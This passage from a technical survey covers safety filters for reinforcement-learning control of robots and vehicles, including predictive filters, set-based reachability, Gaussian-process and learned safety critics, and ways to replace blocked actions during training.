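The proof shows that a plan exists, but the computer still has to find one in time. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that the guarantees of predictive filters depend on the solver finishing in time and do not cover every way it can fail.

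The usual remedy is to store the last plan. If the solver misses its deadline, the safety policy takes the next action from the stored plan, which the proof has already shown to be valid. A 12-action plan can cover 11 missed deadlines in a row, and by then the carriage is at rest. *Safety-Oriented Dynamic Path Planning for Automated Vehicles* (2025) lists this as one option for handling a late solver. Another is to calculate a separate stopping plan on a second computer running in parallel.

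Replaying a stored plan is harder when disturbances can grow. Slip only shifts the carriage along the rail, but a small push can make an upright pendulum diverge from the plan within a few cycles. Wabersich and Zeilinger's proof assumes that a controller could correct such errors, but their method never has to run it because the solver makes a new plan every time. A designer who wants to replay old plans on an unstable machine has to build that controller.

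Even a solver that meets its deadline takes time, and the carriage travels 18 cm in one cycle at 1.8 m/s. The calculation should therefore start from where the machine will be when the solver finishes. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning via Action Projection using Reachability Analysis* (Kochdumper, Krasowski and colleagues, 2022) describes how to do this. The designer reserves a fixed computing time, predicts every state the machine could reach by the end of it, and starts the calculation from those states.

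If a disturbance exceeds the bound, there may be no valid plan. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) adds a second optimisation problem that allows violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, which steers the machine back towards states where the original problem can be solved. Solving both problems takes more computation. In *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (2024), it took 500 ms on average for a miniature race car that needed a command every 20 ms. That paper replaces part of the calculation with a neural network, which brings back the approximation errors of learned value functions.

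### Enclosing every possible outcome

Set-based reachability calculates a region that contains every state the machine could reach, given all the disturbances within their bounds. The region must have a shape that a computer can handle quickly, and a common choice is the zonotope. It consists of a centre $c$ and generator vectors $q_1, \dots, q_p$, each of which stretches the set in one direction:

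$$\mathcal{Z} = \{\, c + \xi_1 q_1 + \dots + \xi_p q_p \;:\; -1 \le \xi_i \le 1 \,\}$$

Suppose the carriage's sensors may be wrong by 1 cm and 0.05 m/s, and its brakes deliver 2 m/s² give or take 0.1. After 0.9 s of full braking, its distance from the stop and its speed lie in the zonotope with

$$c = \begin{pmatrix} 0.29 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.01 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_2 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.045 \\ 0.05 \end{pmatrix}, \quad q_3 = \begin{pmatrix} -0.041 \\ 0.09 \end{pmatrix}.$$

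The generator $q_2$, for example, shows that a carriage that started 0.05 m/s faster is now 4.5 cm closer to the stop. To find the smallest possible distance without trying every combination of errors, the computer subtracts the size of each generator's first entry from the centre's: 0.29 − 0.01 − 0.045 − 0.041 ≈ 0.19 m. The carriage may still be moving at up to 0.14 m/s, so the calculation continues until the carriage is certain to be at rest, less than a centimetre further on. A full check must also enclose the motion between these moments.

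Ordinary zonotopes have flat sides, so they fit curved regions loosely. They also do not preserve how a curved region depends on the action. Kochdumper and colleagues use polynomial zonotopes, in which the factors $\xi_i$ may be squared or multiplied together. They calculate the reachable set once for all available actions, then use it to determine which are safe.

For the carriage, write the proposed acceleration as $a = 2\xi$. If it accelerates at $a$ for one cycle and then brakes fully, its distance from the stop when it halts is

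$$0.11 - 0.19\,\xi - 0.01\,\xi^2 + 0.02\,\zeta \text{ metres},$$

where $\zeta$, also between −1 and 1, stands for 2 cm of uncertainty from all other causes. The safety policy can choose $\xi$ but not $\zeta$, so it assumes the worst, $\zeta = -1$. The distance is then non-negative as long as $\xi$ is at most 0.46, which means an acceleration of up to 0.92 m/s². If the task policy proposes 2 m/s², the safety policy returns 0.92. An ordinary zonotope cannot contain the term $\xi^2$ and has to treat it as an unknown number between 0 and 1. That lowers the limit to 0.84 m/s², which is also safe but less permissive.

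Obstacles in open space make the search harder. To avoid a box, a robot must stay beyond at least one of its sides, and the solver must choose which. These choices can make the problem very slow to solve, so Kochdumper and colleagues sometimes fall back on ordinary zonotopes to simplify it. They tested the method in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios. Without the check, a trained driving policy collided in 10 of them. With it, the policy had no collisions and reached its goal in 96.25% of scenarios, up from 95.35%.

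Their basic method guarantees safety only up to its horizon. To extend the guarantee, they suggest either making every plan end at a standstill or adding a separate planner that always has a safe manoeuvre ready.

### Fail-safe trajectories near people

Thumm and Althoff apply that idea to a six-joint arm in *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*. The task policy sets new target joint positions every 200 ms. The safety policy runs every 4 ms and always has a fail-safe trajectory ready that stops the arm along its intended path.

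In each cycle, the safety policy appends a new fail-safe trajectory to the next short piece of the intended movement. It computes one region containing all the space the arm could pass through before it stops, and another containing all the space a person could reach in the same time. If the regions do not overlap, the arm carries out the next piece. If they do, the arm follows the fail-safe trajectory from the previous check and returns to its task once a new movement passes the check. Since every fail-safe trajectory ends with the arm at rest, the induction used for the backup controller applies here too.

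The regions are made of capsules, which are cylinders with rounded ends. Two capsules overlap if the distance between their centre lines is less than the sum of their radii, so the test is very fast. The calculation assumes that no part of a person moves faster than 2 m/s. At the limits used in the experiment, a joint turning at full speed needs a little over 0.2 s to stop, and a person can move about 0.45 m in that time.

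In simulations with recorded human movements, the arm hit the person in about 20% of episodes without the safety policy and never with it. In about 10% of episodes the person walked into the arm after it had stopped, which passive safety permits. The guarantee assumes that the arm follows its commanded path exactly and that the sensors locate the person within a known error.

### Computing time and caution

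The times below come from different computers and tasks, so they show what is feasible but can't be used to rank the methods. *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* (2026) is included to show that a graphics processor can predict the results of 1,024 control sequences in parallel. The figures for Kiemel and Kröger are averages over the slowest simulated episode.

| Work | Machine | Looks ahead | Computing time | Time available |
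|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiemel and Kröger | arm, 7 joints | 0.1 s plus a full stop | 20 ms | 100 ms |
| Kiemel and Kröger | four-armed robot, 33 joints | 0.1 s plus a full stop | 161 ms | 100 ms |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | simulated drone in a vertical plane | 0.5 s | 4 ms | 20 ms |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | simulated car in traffic | 0.8 s | 43 ms | 400 ms |
| Kochdumper and colleagues | small racing car | 2 s | 140 ms | replans when ready |
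| Thumm and Althoff | simulated arm, 6 joints | until the arm stops | 0.5 ms | 4 ms |
| *Online, Reachability-Aware, Sampling-Based Motion Planning* | palm-sized car | 0.6 s | about 17 ms | not fixed |

Some checks can miss their deadline even when the average check is fast enough. Without the torque check, the four-armed robot needed 7.82 s of computing for 8 s of motion, but some individual checks took longer than the 100 ms allowed. Kiemel and Kröger suggest testing distances less often and compensating with a larger safety distance, which reduces computing time but blocks more actions.

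Much of the computing can also be done before the run. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig used a predictive filter while training a small Crazyflie drone. In *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024), they observe that such filters tend to need more computing during operation than other safety filters but less beforehand. Kochdumper and colleagues reduce the computing during operation by calculating reachable sets in advance. They needed 256 sets for a drone moving in a vertical plane, and the number grows exponentially with the number of variables, so the method has the same scaling problem as a grid.

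Each method blocks some safe actions, for a different reason. Simulating a backup controller misses any escape that the controller would not take. A predictive filter loses usable space to its safety margins and may fail to find a plan that exists. Set-based methods enclose more states than the machine can reach. Kochdumper and colleagues show that finer time steps and smaller sets can make this excess arbitrarily small, but they require more computing.

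There is little direct evidence on how much these differences matter. On a simulated drone flying through a tunnel of obstacles, Kochdumper and colleagues compared their method, which uses polynomial zonotopes, with an earlier one that plans with a simplified model. Both intervened in 88% of time steps. The average correction was about 7% smaller with their method (1.13 m/s) than with the earlier one (1.22 m/s). Neither figure measures how many of the blocked actions were unsafe.

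## How are unsafe actions identified without a reliable model?

The methods described so far need a model of the machine and a bound on the model's errors. Some machines, such as soft silicone limbs, are too complicated to model well, and others change as they wear or carry different loads. A safety policy can instead learn from data which actions are dangerous. But data cover only situations that have already occurred, so every such method needs an assumption about situations that have not.

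### Predictions with a margin for uncertainty

A Gaussian process predicts a quantity from past measurements and gives a standard deviation for each prediction. The designer first chooses a kernel, a function $\kappa$ that sets how closely the outcomes in two situations $z$ and $z'$ should resemble each other. A common choice is

$$\kappa(z,z') = \alpha^2 \exp\!\Big(-\frac{(z-z')^2}{2\ell^2}\Big),$$

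where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation before any measurements and $\ell$ is the distance over which outcomes change noticeably. With past measurements $y$, the prediction $m$ and its variance are

$$m(z) = \kappa_z^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma^2(z) = \kappa(z,z) - \kappa_z^\top (K + \sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} \kappa_z.$$

The matrix $K$ contains the similarities between the measured situations, the vector $\kappa_z$ contains their similarities to the new one, and $\sigma_n^2$ is the variance of the measurement noise.

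Suppose the carriage has to brake with different loads. A simple model predicts that it will stop 0.30 m short of the end stop, and a Gaussian process with $\alpha = 0.17$ m and $\ell = 6$ kg learns the model's error. In one precisely measured trial with 10 kg, the carriage stops exactly where the model predicted. The predicted clearance therefore stays at 0.30 m for other loads, but its standard deviation rises to 0.08 m at 13 kg and 0.12 m at 15 kg.

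The safety policy subtracts three standard deviations from each predicted clearance. At 13 kg this leaves 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 m, so the action passes. At 15 kg it leaves 0.30 − 0.36 = −0.06 m, so the action fails, although the predicted clearance is the same.

The kernel's assumption of smoothness takes the place of a model. If the wheels suddenly begin to slip above 12 kg, the trial at 10 kg does not reveal this, and the safety policy may approve a run at 13 kg that ends in a collision.

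The standard deviations must also be calibrated, meaning that large errors are as rare as the standard deviations imply. Curi, Lederer and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Confidence-Based Filters*, state this as a condition on the true dynamics $f$. With high probability,

$$|f(s,a) - m(s,a)| \le \beta\,\sigma(s,a)$$

must hold for all states and actions at once. This is much stricter than being right about a single action. A normally distributed error has a 0.13% chance of exceeding three standard deviations in the dangerous direction. With independent errors, a carriage that takes 36,000 actions an hour would exceed that limit about 49 times an hour.

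Curi and colleagues treat every model within these limits as plausible. Their safety policy picks the action closest to the proposed one, among those that keep the expected penalty for unsafe behaviour below a threshold under the worst plausible model. To find a backup controller, they let an imaginary opponent choose the model's error within the limits, which turns uncertainty about the model into a disturbance.

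Calibration often fails because the time needed for the exact calculation grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes a thousand times as long. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* that a faster approximation usually underestimates the uncertainty. They use this approximation anyway, but set the margin from the model's observed errors.

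### Exploring outwards from a safe region

The same kind of check can guide the collection of new data. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, starts from a few settings known to be safe and gradually expands that set. It assumes a limit on how quickly the outcome can change as the setting changes.

Suppose the carriage always starts full braking 1.10 m from the stop, and the designer wants to know how fast it may be going at that point. The true clearance is $1.10 - v^2/4$, but the algorithm does not know this. It knows only the designer's assumption that an extra 1 m/s costs at most 1.2 m of clearance. A trial at 1.0 m/s leaves 0.85 m, so every speed up to

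$$1.0 + \frac{0.85}{1.2} = 1.71 \text{ m/s}$$

must be safe. A trial at 1.71 m/s raises the limit to 2.02 m/s, and a trial there raises it to 2.09 m/s. The true limit is 2.10 m/s, and the carriage has approached it without a collision. Had the designer assumed a cost of only 0.5 m, the algorithm could have gone straight from 1.0 to 2.7 m/s, and the carriage would have hit the stop at 1.7 m/s.

When measurements are noisy, SafeOpt uses the pessimistic end of the Gaussian process's range instead of the measured value. It tries the setting with the most uncertain outcome among those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region. It cannot find safe settings beyond a wide band of unsafe ones.

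In 2017 Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues took an idea similar to SafeOpt, which tunes a handful of settings, and applied it to the states of a moving machine. Their method uses a Lyapunov function, a number that behaves like energy and is lowest at the target state. If the number falls at every step from every state where it is below some level, it cannot rise above that level. The method uses a Gaussian process to find the highest level for which the number falls even under the pessimistic prediction. From the actions that are sure to keep the number below that level, it then tries those with the most uncertain results, updates the Gaussian process and looks for a higher level.

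*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) objects that the method requires knowledge of the specific machine. The method also needs a limit on how sharply the controller's output can change, and for a neural network that limit may be too large to be useful. If the assumed limit is too small, the check can miss unsafe states between the points it tests.

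### A shield that checks for recovery

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a Gaussian process with Bastani's check, which simulates a backup controller. The designer again supplies the backup controller and a region where it is known to keep the machine safe indefinitely. In place of an exact model, the Gaussian process predicts the result of the proposed action and of up to $N$ cycles of the backup controller. The prediction starts from the measured state and the known sensor noise and carries the uncertainty forward from cycle to cycle. The safety policy then draws an ellipsoid around each predicted state, wide enough to match the chosen risk. It accepts the action if no ellipsoid contains a failure state and the last one lies inside the region the designer supplied.

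The designer gives each action a risk allowance $\varepsilon_t$. If the allowances add up to $\varepsilon$, the chance of any failure during the run is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, an allowance of 1 in 10,000 over 1,000 steps gives a bound of 10%. Sharing out a budget prevents small risks from adding up unnoticed, but it makes the shield strict on long runs. For a run of unlimited length, the allowances can shrink as

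$$\varepsilon_t = \frac{6\,\varepsilon}{\pi^2 (t+1)^2}.$$

If the total risk is limited to 10%, the first action may carry a risk of 6%, but the thousandth only about 6 in 100 million.

The bound requires a valid backup controller, a calibrated Gaussian process and predictions that are close to normally distributed. Goodall and Belardinelli tested the normality condition. It held well in some tasks, but in one obstacle task 13 of the 21 predicted steps failed the statistical tests. The bound also looks optimistic, because the ellipsoid's width only limits the risk of crossing one straight boundary at one moment. The total risk can be higher when a prediction covers several boundaries and up to 100 moments, but the proof does not add these risks together.

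Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield in simulation on ten tasks, running each five times. By the end of training, the shielded learner had no failures in any of them. In one obstacle task, it earned a reward of 22.9 without failing, while a learner constrained only by a limit on average failures earned 34.2 but failed in every episode.

Failures occurred early in training, before the Gaussian process was calibrated. On a real machine, those failures would do the damage that the shield is meant to prevent. In a hopping task with 11 state variables, the shield intervened at every step, so the learner never controlled the robot and earned only the reward for staying upright. The backup controller for this task came from the simulator's equations. With the shield, the designer therefore doesn't need a good model of the machine's whole range of motion, but may still need one near its resting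 state.

Computing time is another obstacle. In a timing test on a cart that balances a pole, choosing an action with a 20-cycle recovery took 1.65 seconds. Checking by random simulation would have taken longer, because 5,000 samples took 36 seconds and about 46,000 are needed to establish a risk of 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence.

In *RECREG* (2026), Goodall and Belardinelli extend the approach to finite models with unknown transition probabilities. Their guarantee replaces smoothness with coverage, because the learner must have tried every action in every state often enough. The required number of visits grows in proportion to

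$$\left(\frac{H}{\varepsilon'}\right)^2 |S| \,\log\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps within which danger must show itself, $\varepsilon'$ the tolerated error, $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee is wrong, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ the numbers of states and actions. The coarse carriage model has 28 states and three actions. With $H = 10$, $\varepsilon' = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and leaving out a constant factor, each action needs about 200 million trials in each state. At ten trials a second, that is eight months for each of the 84 combinations. This is a worst-case figure, and in small simulated worlds the method usually reached its safety target. If the data miss a combination, though, the guarantee no longer applies.

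### The one-step safety layer

A model-free method does not try to predict the machine's whole next state. An early example from 2018, by Dalal and colleagues, predicts only the quantity that must stay within a limit, such as a temperature or the closeness of a wall. A small neural network estimates how sensitive that quantity $c$ is to each part of the action:

$$c(\text{next state}) \approx c(s) + g(s)^\top a$$

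If the limit is $C$ and the task policy proposes $\tilde a$, the smallest sufficient correction has a simple formula:

$$a = \tilde a - \lambda\, g(s), \qquad \lambda = \max\Big\{0,\; \frac{c(s) + g(s)^\top \tilde a - C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\Big\}$$

The formula assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, then tested it in four simulated tasks with a ball or a spaceship. The learner broke no limits in ten runs of each task. Penalties for approaching the walls did not prevent violations at any setting they tried. They also found that random actions made better training data for safety than repeating one action throughout each episode, although the repetitive data gave more accurate predictions.

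This method replaces the model with an assumption that a correction in one or a few steps is enough to prevent a failure. The carriage violates that assumption. Suppose it is 0.30 m from the stop and moving at 1.8 m/s, and the safety policy requires 5 cm of clearance after the next cycle. Even with an exact one-step prediction, the policy would allow full acceleration, which leaves the carriage 0.11 m from the stop. To keep the required clearance in the following cycle, the carriage would need to brake at 28 m/s², 14 times its limit. Dalal and colleagues left a gap in front of each wall to allow for inertia, but a fast or heavy machine needs a gap as long as its braking distance.

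### How a safety critic learns

Safety critics are neural networks that learn from recorded outcomes whether an action is likely to lead to failure eventually. *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) describes two early designs. SQRL (2020) trains a critic in advance and uses it to restrict the task policy on later tasks. Recovery RL (2021) adds a separate policy that learns to escape from danger.

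A critic's estimate of an action's risk depends on which policy controls the machine afterwards. In Recovery RL, the critic estimates the risk if the task and recovery policies continue to operate together. Goodall and Belardinelli instead estimate the risk if the backup takes over after one action. The carriage at 1.10 m and 1.8 m/s can accelerate gently for one cycle and still stop safely if it then brakes. If a half-trained task policy usually accelerates again, the training records will contain collisions after gentle acceleration. A critic trained on those records will block gentle acceleration here, even though it is safe if the backup takes over in time.

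*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) trains a critic for a simulated four-legged robot. The training data comes from letting the robot walk, and each recorded state is labelled by whether the robot fell within the next $H$ steps. States just before a fall get more weight than earlier ones, because their link to the fall is clearer. Extra terms in the training objective discourage abrupt changes in the critic's output.

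Falls become rare as the robot improves. If only one state in a thousand precedes a fall, a critic that labels everything safe is right 99.9% of the time. Ju and colleagues therefore store dangerous states separately and include a fixed share of them in every training batch. This also keeps the critic from forgetting failures the robot no longer makes, but it makes the critic's output overstate the risk. In this example, if half of each batch is dangerous, a perfectly trained critic will score a state with a true 1% risk at about 91%.

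The critic also has to evaluate states unlike its training data. Ju and colleagues train several critics and average the most pessimistic predictions, assuming that the critics' predictions will differ in unfamiliar states. Their safety policy also makes smaller corrections when the predictions differ, whereas a Gaussian-process check becomes stricter as uncertainty grows. If all the critics make the same mistake, comparing their predictions won't reveal it.

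In tests with random pushes, faulty actions and uneven ground, the robot succeeded more often with this critic than with no critic or with a learned one-step barrier condition. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and often too cautious.

### Setting the threshold

The critic outputs a number, so the designer has to choose a threshold for blocking an action. Sue and colleagues design their training reward so that the correct threshold is zero in theory. Their critic uses Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the total discounted reward following each action. The machine earns up to 1 point for each safe step, with more points the further it is from danger, and receives a large penalty for failing.

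A fixed penalty would not separate safe from unsafe states. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty of 100 points that arrives after 300 steps counts for only about 5 points at the start. The safe steps before it can be worth up to 95 points, so a state that inevitably leads to failure could still have a positive total. Sue and colleagues make the penalty grow with time to cancel the discount. At step 300 it is about 2,040 points, which counts for 100 at the start, more than the safe steps could have earned.

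With perfect learning, every state in the safe set then has a positive value and every other state has a negative one. In practice, some learned values are wrong, so the guarantee no longer holds. The designer can compensate by raising the threshold until failures stop in tests. In a simulated driving task with a threshold of about 67, none of ten trained versions failed in 100 test episodes each. The average reward was 7.1, compared with 46.4 for a task policy that almost always failed. With another task policy, the same safety policy allowed failures in 1.2% of episodes.

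Sue and colleagues also tested the method on a real silicone limb that bends when an electric current heats wires inside it. They trained the critic in a data-driven simulator with a typical error of about 15°, and required the limb to stay within 30° of vertical. On the real limb they needed a threshold of 90, which made the safety policy very conservative, but the limb stayed within its limit in the recorded runs. This threshold applies only to that limb and simulator, because the method has no formula for calculating a threshold from the modelling error.

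### Where the failures come from

A critic cannot learn to recognise failures that are absent from its training data. If the carriage has always braked early, the data contains no examples of late braking. The critic will still score late braking, but the score depends on how the network happens to extrapolate from early braking.

Failures are easy to produce in simulation, so Ju and colleagues and Sue and colleagues train there. But the critic may then miss failures that the simulator does not reproduce. Another option is to treat a harmless event as the failure. Dalal and colleagues suggest setting a limit below the real one and switching to a cautious controller whenever the machine crosses the lower limit. For the carriage, training could use a virtual end stop placed a full braking distance before the real one, with a separate brake that stops the carriage if it passes the virtual stop.

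This kind of stand-in works when the dangerous quantity builds up predictably and a reliable controller can still intervene. It works less well for a walking robot, which may have no reliable way to recover once it starts to fall.

### Camera images and unfamiliar robots

Many robots have no sensor that measures the distance to every obstacle and must rely on cameras. An image contains too many numbers for a grid, so a neural network compresses it into a shorter list, called a latent state. A safety critic uses this list to identify unsafe actions. Instead of using a reliable model, this approach assumes that the latent state keeps everything relevant to safety. If the compression drops a thin cable or a glass door, the critic cannot take it into account.

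The image-based version of Goodall and Belardinelli's *RECREG* learns to predict how the latent state will change. It simulates the proposed action followed by the backup policy, and estimates how often the simulated runs end in a violation. In the video game *Seaquest*, it earned more reward than the comparison methods and had a low violation rate. Any guarantee depends on how accurate the learned predictions are.

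*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one critic for several two-armed robots. An existing network converts colour and depth images into a description of the scene and of each arm segment. The network works from a single moment, so *CrossSafe* adds each segment's speed. It also adds the distance and direction from each segment to the objects around it. The critic learns a value function from this description, and a shared backup policy moves the joints when the value of a proposed action is negative. The backup has to control joints rather than hand positions because the same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle but not another's.

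The team tested five simulated robots on five tasks. A drinks carton that the task planner did not know about was in the way. The table shows the percentage of episodes with a collision. The last column gives results for a critic trained only on the other four robots.

| Robot | No safety policy | Trained on this robot and others | Trained only on other robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2 | 42.5 | 40.0 |
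| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4 | 13.3 | 44.4 |
| Franka Panda | 66.0 | 57.1 | 60.4 |
| UR5 | 61.2 | 56.9 | 48.4 |
| Piper | 51.6 | 29.3 | 56.0 |
| Average | 64.1 | 39.8 | 49.8 |

Some of what the critic learned transferred to unfamiliar robots. Collisions fell on four of the five, including the Panda, which has seven joints per arm while the others have six. Critics trained on four robots had an average collision rate of 49.8% on an unfamiliar robot, compared with 54.4% for critics trained on one. But the safety policy made collisions more frequent on the Piper, and the method includes no way to predict this beforehand.

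Robots using the method from Tabbara and colleagues still collide in half their episodes, which is not safe enough for use near people, and the paper states that the method has no formal guarantee. The method is also too slow for the control rate they used, because each decision took 73 ms on a data-centre graphics processor and the simulated robots needed a command every 40 ms. A real arm would keep moving during that delay, whereas a simulator can pause.

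## What replaces a blocked action, and does blocking harm learning?

When a safety policy blocks an action, it has to send the motors another one before the cycle ends. The replacement determines how the machine moves and affects what the task policy learns.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues divide the methods they survey into masking, replacement and projection. These methods act differently when the carriage is again 1.10 m from the end stop and moving at 1.8 m/s. Its safe actions then run from −2 to 1.12 m/s², but the task policy would choose to accelerate at 2 m/s².

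Masking removes the unsafe actions before the task policy chooses. If the list of actions is finite, each unsafe action gets a probability of zero, and the probabilities of the others rise in proportion:

$$\pi_{\text{mask}}(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \pi(a' \mid s)} \quad \text{for } a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$$

Suppose the carriage can only brake at 2 m/s², coast, or accelerate at 2 m/s², and the task policy gives these actions probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60%. Masking removes acceleration and rescales the other probabilities to 25% for braking and 75% for coasting.

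For a continuous range, Krasowski and colleagues squeeze all possible proposals into the safe range. If proposals run from $l$ to $u$ and safe actions from $l_s$ to $u_s$, a proposal $\tilde a$ becomes

$$a = l_s + (\tilde a - l)\,\frac{u_s - l_s}{u - l}.$$

For the carriage, a proposal of 2 becomes 1.12 m/s², but a proposal of 0 becomes −0.44, although coasting was safe. Their version also requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range, which would limit the carriage to actions from −1.12 to 1.12 and rule out full braking.

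Replacement lets safe proposals through and swaps each unsafe one for an action that may have nothing to do with it:

$$a = \begin{cases} \tilde a & \text{if } \tilde a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s) \\ \psi(s) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The replacement $\psi(s)$ usually comes from the backup controller, so the carriage brakes at −2 m/s². It can also be a random draw from the safe actions, which averages −0.44 m/s² for the carriage.

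Projection applies the safe action closest to the proposal, as the barrier-based and predictive methods do:

$$a = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} \|a' - \tilde a\|$$

For the carriage this is 1.12 m/s².

To replace an action, a safety policy needs only a way to check the proposed action and one action known to be safe. Masking needs the whole set of safe actions, so if the possible actions form a finite list, the computer has to check each of them. Projection needs a solver, and it also needs a backup, because Krasowski and colleagues found that small numerical errors could leave the solver without a solution.

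Projection changes the proposal least, but it can leave the machine with few safe actions in the next cycle. If the carriage accelerates at 1.12 m/s² for one cycle, it reaches the edge of the safe set, where practically the only safe action is full braking. If it brakes at −2 m/s², any acceleration up to 1.47 m/s² is safe in the next cycle. Krasowski and colleagues found in their experiments that a few unsafe proposals in a row quickly shrank the set of safe actions, and they suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the set.

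The methods also change which actions the learner explores. If an untrained task policy proposes every acceleration from −2 to 2 m/s² equally often, 22% of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes all of these to 1.12 m/s², and a braking backup changes them to −2 m/s², so the learner gathers a lot of data about one action. Random replacement and continuous masking instead spread the actions evenly over the safe range.

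### What the learner records

After each cycle, the learner stores the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If the safety policy changed the action, the designer has to decide which action goes into the record.

Suppose projection reduces a proposed acceleration from 2 to 1.12 m/s². If the learner records the proposed value, its data will show that an acceleration of 2 m/s² raised the speed from 1.80 to 1.91 m/s. That record accurately describes the carriage and safety policy together, but not the carriage alone. Proposing 1.12 m/s² would give the same result, so the learner has no reason to switch and may go on proposing 2 indefinitely.

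If the learner records the executed action, the data describe the carriage correctly. However, on-policy algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) assume that the current task policy chose the recorded actions, which is false when a blocked action has been replaced. Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions regardless of how they were chosen, but they get no data on the blocked actions and must extrapolate their estimates for them.

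A learner can also store both versions of the transition, the proposed action with a penalty and the executed action with the ordinary reward.

With masking over a finite list, the proposed and executed actions are the same. Q-learning needs a different adjustment. It estimates an action's value $Q(s,a)$ from the reward and the best action available afterwards, and that best action must be a safe one:

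$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s')} Q(s',a')$$

Otherwise, the learner would value a state for rewards that it can earn only through blocked actions.

### Penalties for interventions

A penalty gives the learner a reason to stop proposing unsafe actions. It can be a fixed amount for each intervention, or it can grow with the size of the correction:

$$r' = r - \lambda\,\|\tilde a - a\|^2$$

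When the carriage's task policy proposes an acceleration of 2 m/s², projection changes the action by 0.88 m/s², while a braking backup changes it by 4 m/s². The penalty is λ times the square of the change, which gives 0.77λ for projection and 16λ for the braking backup. The weight λ therefore has to suit the method used to replace blocked actions.

In principle, penalizing corrections should not change which policy is best, although penalizing crashes can, as the earlier example of a stationary cart showed. If projection reduces a proposed 2 m/s² to 1.12 m/s², the task policy can get the same result without a penalty by proposing 1.12 m/s² itself. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore expect an optimal policy trained this way never to need correction, though they add that this is not guaranteed for the policy that training actually produces. The penalty's weight matters in practice partly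 because learners explore by adding noise to their actions. A policy that aims just inside the safe range repeatedly crosses the limit and incurs the penalty, so a large weight teaches it to stay well away from the limit.

### A benchmark of the three methods

The main earlier comparison, by Krasowski and colleagues, used two simulated tasks, balancing an inverted pendulum and holding a drone in position in a vertical plane. They ran five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each, counting PPO with continuous actions and PPO with discrete actions as two algorithms. All the safety policies for a task used the same precomputed safe set, so differences between them came from how they handled unsafe actions.

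No run with a safety policy left the safe set, while learners without one still had violations after their training had settled. In the drone task, replacing blocked actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward of the three methods and intervened much less often than projection. With a penalty for interventions, even a fixed one, both replacement and projection earned more than the average learner without a safety policy.

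Projection did particularly badly when the learner recorded its proposals without a penalty, probably because every proposal between 1.12 and 2 m/s² moves the carriage in the same way, so nothing in the data favours the lower ones. With random replacement, a blocked proposal usually gives a worse result than a well-chosen safe action, and the data reflect that difference. Recording the executed action helped projection but made replacement worse, especially with PPO. Krasowski and colleagues attribute this to the larger changes that replacement makes, which produce actions the task policy would rarely have chosen.

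They recommend replacing a blocked action with one from a backup controller and adding a penalty, because this is simple and was among the best methods they tried. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive controller. This is a reasonable starting point, but the evidence comes from only two tasks, with two and six state variables. Both tasks aim to stay near one point, so braking or returning to the centre rarely conflicts with them. On a machine that has to work close to its limits, such as a racing car, a full-braking backup could reduce performance far more. Continuous masking was also at a disadvantage in the drone task, because its safe range had to be a centred box.

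### Training a drone's policy behind a safety policy

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues studied projection in more detail, using a predictive safety filter and PPO to make a small Crazyflie drone follow a figure of eight. They tested every combination of three changes to training: filtering the actions, penalising the squared correction, and starting each episode only from a state where the filter could find a safe plan. Using all three gave the highest return and the fewest violations during training.

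The first experiments ran in simulation, with 12 state variables and a maximum return of 250. The next table compares ordinary training with training that uses all three changes. A violation means breaking a limit on position, speed or angle, which is not necessarily a crash. The last two columns show how the finished task policy performed with the safety policy on and off.

| Training | Steps with a violation | Return, safety policy on | Return, safety policy off |
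|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Ordinary, violation penalty 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| Filtered, correction weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filtered, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filtered, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Filtered, correction weight 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

Filtering during training prevented all but a few violations, which came from softening the limits so that the solver could always find a solution. Filtering had a much smaller effect on return. The best filtered policy beat the best ordinary one by 2%, while returns typically varied by about 14 points between runs. Filtering also made the controls smoother. With a correction weight of 1, the motor commands changed less than half as fast as after ordinary training without a penalty.

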